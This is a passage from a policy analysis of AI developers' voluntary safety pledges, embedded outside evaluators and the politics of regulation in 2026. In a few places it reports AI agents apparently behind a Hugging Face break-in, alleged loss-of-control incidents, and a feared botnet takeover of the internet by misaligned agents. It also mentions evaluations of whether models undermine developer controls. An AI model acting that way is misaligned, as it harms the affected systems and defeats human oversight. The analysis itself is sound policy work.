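Wang and colleagues would give a zero to a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how. A more worrying error is that a company can score well by publishing an impressive account of a safeguard that hardly works. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

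OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how large this gap can be. The index put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad testing and its use of outside experts. Evidence collection for the index ended about a month after the first signs of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI traced those signs only later, so reviewers who relied on its publications could not have found them. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents that it would not volunteer for an index.

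Evaluators with access inside a company can find problems much sooner. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities that reading Anthropic's safety policy would not have revealed.

Scorecards also rarely record what companies did before they made a promise, which readers need to know to judge whether the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it has done and what it would have done anyway. For the Accord, that would mean a report by the end of March 2027.

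### When the promise itself changes

A developer can also get a perfect score by rewriting a promise before having to act on it. Suppose it promises in January to stop training if a model reaches a certain level of danger, removes the promise in March, and keeps training after a model reaches that level in April. A checker who uses the April text will find no breach. Officials should therefore keep dated copies of every policy and record withdrawn promises separately from kept or broken ones.

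Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, is the best-known case. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause developing more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic could change the policy, but while that version was in force, the commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

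Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead publishes plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone while less careful developers continued, the companies at the frontier would be those with the weakest safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal commentary published the same day, says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also accepts that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

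Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when a competitor is close, which is when the new version lets Anthropic continue. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the industry's changes as a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse its own changes. Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company might achieve little. But governments and customers had used the old pledge to judge the company, and the change should make them trust its remaining pledges less.

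OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Its December 2023 Preparedness Framework allowed further development of a model only if safeguards kept the remaining risk below the "critical" level. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

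The index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

When a company weakens the wording of a commitment, outsiders can no longer say in advance when it has to stop. It may still stop, and Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work after the summer's incidents. An official can limit the damage by asking for 90 days' notice of any change that weakens a commitment, and by making the old text apply to any model already in training.

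### Who can look inside

A government checking a developer's conduct needs someone who can see internal records and talk to employees. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The other candidates for this role are an auditor hired under the Accord and a verifier recognised by California.

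| Who checks | Access | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | Are findings published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor hired under the Accord | Whatever the contract allows | The developer | The developer | Only if the developer agrees |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | METR's donors | In practice, Anthropic | Yes, with limited redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and records for six weeks | Transluce covers its staff, OpenAI covers computing | In practice, OpenAI | Yes, but not results on internal-only models |
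| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and employees for four months | Not in the announced terms | In practice, OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions |
| Verifier recognised by California | Set by contract and state rules | Probably the developer | The developer can switch, and the state can withdraw recognition | Depends on the final rules |

The entries on dismissal for the embedded evaluators are inferences. Developers own the offices and computers these teams use, so they can end a visit by withdrawing access, whatever the contract says about notice.

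**Paid auditors.** Companies have long paid the accountants who audit them, and this can work if the auditor would lose more from a scandal than from losing a client. But a firm that also sells other services to the company has more to lose by criticising it. Anthropic uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that the two have each committed at least $1 billion to new safeguards. If Accenture's evaluators assessed those safeguards, they would be judging their own employer's work.

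Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. An official could turn this into a test by capping how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer and its partners. Suppose an audit firm with $20 million in annual revenue signs a $6 million contract with a developer. It would lose 30% of its income if the developer dropped it. A 10% cap would force it to refuse the contract or find more clients first. The cap would do little to restrain a firm as large as Accenture, so officials would also need to ban large firms from auditing anything they helped to build.

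**Evaluators inside Anthropic.** METR has six people at Anthropic, with company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. METR takes no money from AI companies. It can publish without Anthropic's approval, and if Anthropic insists on removing something in those categories, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

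Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. An official who hears that a developer has "independent evaluators" should therefore ask what level of access each one has.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. METR isn't paid, but it needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep the access its work there depends on. That gives METR some reason to avoid a public argument with Anthropic, even if it never acts on that reason.

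**Evaluators inside OpenAI.** OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four research groups with different tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will review the company's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
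- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's independence is the easiest to question. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

The terms also limit what the others can tell the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an unreleased model had a problem like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the public might never hear about it. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report,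 and Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

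Many safety researchers think these terms break Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

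OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the Accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, whereas Altman promised a particular level of access. An official should therefore judge each promise by its own wording.

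The programme is still a large increase in scrutiny. Six Apollo employees working full time for four months would provide about 500 working days. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, but the researchers reported this problem themselves. The Apollo employees will need the extra time, because a short visit to a company that produces millions of records can find only what the company already knows about and points out.

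**Verifiers recognised by California.** California legislators proposed SB 813 and AB 1405 to give the state a role in choosing who checks AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general recognise private organisations that certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405 provides for a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Legislators amended both bills after introducing them, so officials should take the rules on access, fees and publication from the final text.

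State recognition would let someone other than the developer remove a bad verifier. But if developers can choose among several recognised verifiers, they may pick the most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage bonds could choose the agency that gave the highest rating. California could avoid this problem by assigning verifiers to developers, or by requiring a developer that switches to publish its reasons and the previous verifier's findings.

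### What was in place by December 2026

METR had begun work at Anthropic by 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its four evaluators on 16 November, but not all of them were ready to start. Transluce expected to begin its six-week assessment in early December, so it should finish around mid-January, after the Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. Apollo Research's four-month pilot will end in March if it began when Apollo announced it. METR had only a preliminary agreement for part of its work at OpenAI.

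California's statutes normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, so neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 is likely to have supplied a recognised verifier by December. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI can fairly be judged on the Accord's promise only after 31 December. An official could send all six signatories the same form on 2 January, asking for each auditor's name, start date, scope of work, income from the company and right to publish.

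The answers won't show whether the auditors have any influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. To find out, an official could ask each board committee for a list of the serious problems that outside evaluators reported, what the company did about each one, and whether it acted before or after releasing the model. The official should also require the company to notify the government within a week if it dismisses an evaluator or withdraws access, and let the evaluator give its own account.

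## How leverage changes once developers act together

Developers that agree on safety rules can offer a government more than any one of them could alone. They can also use their agreement to make a law less likely. Economists studied this strategy in the 1990s, when American companies were cutting pollution that no law required them to cut. But a shared standard can also help a government, because legislators can turn it into law.

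### How a joint pledge can head off a law

In March 1995, six large Wall Street firms promised stricter controls on how they sold derivatives, hoping to avoid new legal limits. Five years later, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation, though the pledge was at most one reason among many. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; final version in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, 2000) cites the pledge and models how the strategy works.

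In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. Companies can therefore keep the public out of politics by offering somewhat less than the law would deliver. As a simplified example, if a law would be worth 100 to the public and winning it would cost 30, a voluntary cut worth 70 is enough. If winning would cost more than 100, companies don't have to offer anything. If organising takes very little time and money, companies may have to offer so much that they would rather fight the law.

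Each company would prefer its rivals to pay for the clean-up that prevents a law. Companies that coordinate can overcome this problem, so in the model they can prevent a law in some cases where companies acting separately can't.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this on 17 toxic chemicals that no law restricted at the time. American companies cut their emissions of these chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Emissions per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after adjusting for any effect of pollution on membership. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut emissions of the same 17 chemicals voluntarily. Those emissions fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for the other chemicals companies had to report.

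These figures support the idea that companies clean up when they fear a law, but they don't show that cleaning up prevented one or that coordination mattered. Maxwell and colleagues also cite research that found more voluntary action in industries with many competitors, even though a few companies should find it easier to coordinate than many would.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, heading off a law with voluntary limits can benefit both companies and the public, because neither pays for a political fight. They would let companies coordinate on such limits. However, they assume that a company can't reverse its pollution cuts, perhaps because it has built them into its factories. An AI developer can quickly rewrite a safety policy, so the model's result is a poor guide to pledges about AI.

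### What five developers gain by joining forces

Suppose the testing law in the earlier invented example, which has a 25% chance of passing, would cost each of five developers $400 million a year. A joint pledge by all five cuts the chance to 10%, and each company's pledge contributes three percentage points.

| Who pledges | Chance of a law | Expected cost of the law to each developer | Saving to each developer |
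| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 25% | $100m | None |
| One developer | 22% | $88m | $12m |
| Four developers | 13% | $52m | $48m |
| All five | 10% | $40m | $60m |

If keeping the pledge costs each developer $30 million, a developer that acts alone loses $18 million. If all five act together, each gains $30 million. Developers acting together can therefore make a pledge that none of them would make alone. But a developer that stays out while the other four pledge gains $48 million without paying anything, which is $18 million more than it would gain by joining, so the group needs some way to hold its members to the pledge.

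The government's position gets worse once developers act together. If a law would be worth 100 to the government and the chance of getting it falls from 25% to 10%, the expected value of holding out falls from 25 to 10. A pledge that would be worth 40 if the developers kept all of it is worth 20 if they keep half. The government should have refused that pledge when the chance of a law was 25%, but at 10% it looks acceptable, even though the pledge is no better.

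An official can limit the damage by welcoming the pledge without dropping the bill. The government then gets 20 from the half-kept pledge and a 10% chance of the other 80, for an expected total of 28, slightly more than the 25 it started with. If the developers keep less than about 42% of the pledge, the government is worse off than if they had never made it.

### How a shared standard can lead to a law

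Developers that already follow a standard have less to lose from a law that requires it. They may even want the law, because it would bind competitors that have promised nothing. Legislators also get a text that people with technical knowledge have already worked through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that drafting can be a serious obstacle, in a critique of OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules. Some of the duties listed in the proposal depend on steps that OpenAI didn't mention. For example, a law can't require developers to publish comparable test results until someone has settled what the tests should measure.

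Officials can also deal with the companies all at once. They agreed dates with all six of the Accord's signatories at one meeting on 3 December, whereas the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have sent their demands to companies individually. Officials and signatories repeated at the meeting the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Courts can also use a shared standard to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

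Suppose developers keep only half of the joint pledge, but a law with the same terms as the pledge has a 60% chance of passing. If the law passes and everyone obeys it, the government gets the full 40. If the law doesn't pass, the government still gets 20. The expected value is 32, which is higher than the initial expected value of holding out for the stronger law.

California's experience fits both arguments. In September 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as 16 companies had promised to do in Seoul in May 2024. The voluntary practice became a legal duty in about 16 months, but SB 53 was milder than the vetoed bill.

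### When rivals keep their safety commitments

A joint pledge can influence a law in either direction only if it lasts, but each developer is tempted to cut corners while the others are careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when rivals keep such pledges.

In their model, two developers race for a large prize. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but runs a risk r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is much larger than the cost of precautions, the results depend on two thresholds:

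- Both developers do better if both are careful when r is above 1 − 1/s.
- Carefulness spreads without any enforcement only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer beats a careful rival to the prize.

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, both companies would gain from being careful, but competition pushes them towards carelessness. Below 33%, risk-taking is the better choice in the model, so punishing all of it would prevent useful innovation.

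Han and colleagues then let the developers make a commitment before the race. It takes effect only if both agree, and the rival or an outside institution can slow down a developer that breaks it. A developer that refuses to commit faces no penalty. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 players who copy whoever does better.

In much of the range where safe development needs support to prevail, the most successful players commit to safety, act safely if their rival also commits, and punish rivals who break their commitment. Commitments hold best when a penalty hurts the violator much more than the player imposing it. When it hurts both about equally, some players promise safety and then ignore it.

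The model makes cooperation look easier than it is, because it assumes that players always discover a breach. It also counts a disaster as a loss only to the careless developer. If it included harm to everyone else, safety would be the better choice at much lower levels of risk. The published version has only two players at a time, though Han and colleagues expect similar results with more. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) suggests that regulation is less necessary when some players have far more connections and influence than others.

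By signing the Accord, all five leading developers made the mutual commitment the model requires. But the Accord sets no penalty for breaches, and outsiders will struggle to detect them. Anthropic's revised safety policy resembles the winning strategy in one respect, since the company no longer promises to pause when a competitor is close behind, but no competitor has promised to pause in return.

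Reputation might provide some of the missing punishment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could encourage developers to adopt precautions that job candidates know about, but it does little to expose a broken promise inside a company.

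### What developers asked for and what they signed

In 2026, two signatories of the Accord asked for much more than the Accord contains. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for such a coalition the same month. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

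Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed first placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then having companies in democracies agree on standards and speed limits, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

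The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted regulation to cover developers that wouldn't cooperate, and wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the offer on evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

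| Issue | What Anthropic or OpenAI asked for | What the Accord contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Both wanted mandatory rules | A voluntary promise that may become law "over time" |
| Dangerous models | Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block them | No government power |
| Penalties | Anthropic wanted fines tied to global revenue | None |
| Outside checks | Anthropic wanted evaluators with employee-like access in every company | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses, with no set level of access |
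| Pace of development | Anthropic wanted agreed limits | None |

The newsletter AI Central claims that the Accord asked for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. The claim is fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had reportedly helped defeat a stronger federal plan. An agreement all six would sign could not go much further than those two would accept. The president's hostility to regulation would also have limited it.

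Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by asking for a law in September, when nobody expected one to pass, but they repeated their requests after the November elections had made one more likely. Amodei's November essay outlined legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, permanent evaluators, slower frontier development, and limits on AI systems that build their successors without human control. The repeated requests are hard to explain if the two companies signed the Accord to avoid regulation. Whether they lobby for a particular bill that would cost them money will be a better test of their support for regulation.

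### Whether the government waited

The executive branch let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic settle standards first, and later praised "self-policing". This is close to what Maxwell and colleagues describe, except that the administration had doubts about regulation long before the companies organised.

The Accord seems to have had less effect in Congress. AI Central reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, described it as voluntary, while the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". Lori Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act required more of developers than the July version. Some members may have privately treated the Accord as a reason to wait, but Congress had almost no time left before the elections anyway. The election result then probably changed the odds of a law more than the Accord had, so the record doesn't show how much effect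 the Accord had on its own.

Opponents of regulation can also use an existing law as a reason to wait. New York's city council held a hearing on a package of AI bills on 5 October. In testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz argued that the council should ask whether it needed the bills, because the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act (*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, 2026). A legislature that turns a modest industry standard into law may therefore make stronger rules harder to pass later.

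### Money on both sides

Developers and their backers also spend on elections to try to change a law's chances of passing. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The committee wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

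Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Meta set up its own political committees and planned to spend about $65 million, mainly on state races.

Brockman donated as an individual and later signed the Accord for OpenAI. His donations are consistent with OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules if the goal is a federal law that replaces stricter state ones. Anthropic, by contrast, wants state laws to remain unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, according to Quartz (2026).

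Developers' spending on lobbying is also uneven. In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported about $24 million, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI, and all three figures predate the main fights over frontier models. Officials can get more current figures from the reports for the last quarter of 2026, which are due on 20 January 2027. Those reports won't include everything, because some political groups don't have to name their donors.

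The invented example helps explain why companies spend so much. The law would cost five developers a total of $2 billion a year, so lowering its chance of passing by one percentage point saves them an expected $20 million a year. A $100 million campaign would pay for itself within a year if it lowered that chance by more than five points.

Divisions among developers help a government. At least one large frontier AI developer is paying to elect supporters of stronger rules, whereas Maxwell and colleagues assume that all companies in an industry want the same weak ones.

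### Rules that only large developers can afford

Critics suspect that the leading developers want regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors more. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $30 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $40 billion, but 15% for one earning $200 million. AI Central makes this argument about the Accord, whose signatories already have safety teams and board committees. If Congress wrote the same four layers of control into law, smaller companies would have to build them from scratch.

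Limits on the pace of development could protect the leading developers even if complying cost nothing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic at the expense of newcomers. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's worries may be sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

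A limit's effect on competition depends on how legislators write it. If every developer has to improve its models more slowly, the leader keeps its lead. If the limit applies only to models above a high level of capability, competitors below that level can catch up.

The developers' best reply is that they have asked for rules that would cost them more than anyone else. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. A company with $200 million in revenue would be exempt unless its research spending exceeded that limit. Fines tied to global revenue would also fall hardest on the largest companies. Anthropic has accepted evaluators who can publish unwelcome findings,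 and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety.

Lawfare reports that startups dispute that revenue-based exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. One plausible reason is that business customers may demand the same audits from every supplier. Anthropic chose to admit its evaluators and could change the terms, whereas a legal duty would bind it.

The accusation that developers support a rule out of self-interest is strongest when established companies would control who gets certified, and weakest when a public agency applies a rule with a high threshold. A developer can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, so officials should judge the rule by its effects. It would help to ask companies just below the threshold what the rule would cost them, and to make an agency responsible for updating the threshold as training becomes cheaper.

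### Business customers organise too

Companies that use AI have started to form groups of their own. In July 2026, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, began recruiting businesses to the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which shares information about threats. The effort reached more than 40 companies in industries such as banking, energy, water and airlines, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*.

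On 19 November, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council to seek more influence over policy (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). John Bailey, an adviser to the council, complained that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses using their models. Those businesses may then face a risk they don't know about.

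In terms of Maxwell and colleagues' model, business customers make it harder for AI developers to prevent a law. Ordinary consumers find it difficult to organise, but these companies already have lawyers and lobbyists, so developers would have to offer them more to keep them out of the debate. The companies can also threaten to take their business elsewhere.

The council won't always side with a regulator. Bailey warned that suddenly shutting down a model after a safety incident could disrupt critical systems that depend on it. The council could therefore support mandatory incident reports and still oppose an order to withdraw a dangerous model. It also wants to promote AI's benefits to a sceptical public. An official could gain the council's support by requiring developers to warn affected customers when they report an incident to the government. In return, companies that run critical systems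 could agree to keep a tested backup, so that a regulator could order a model's withdrawal without shutting down a bank or grounding an airline.
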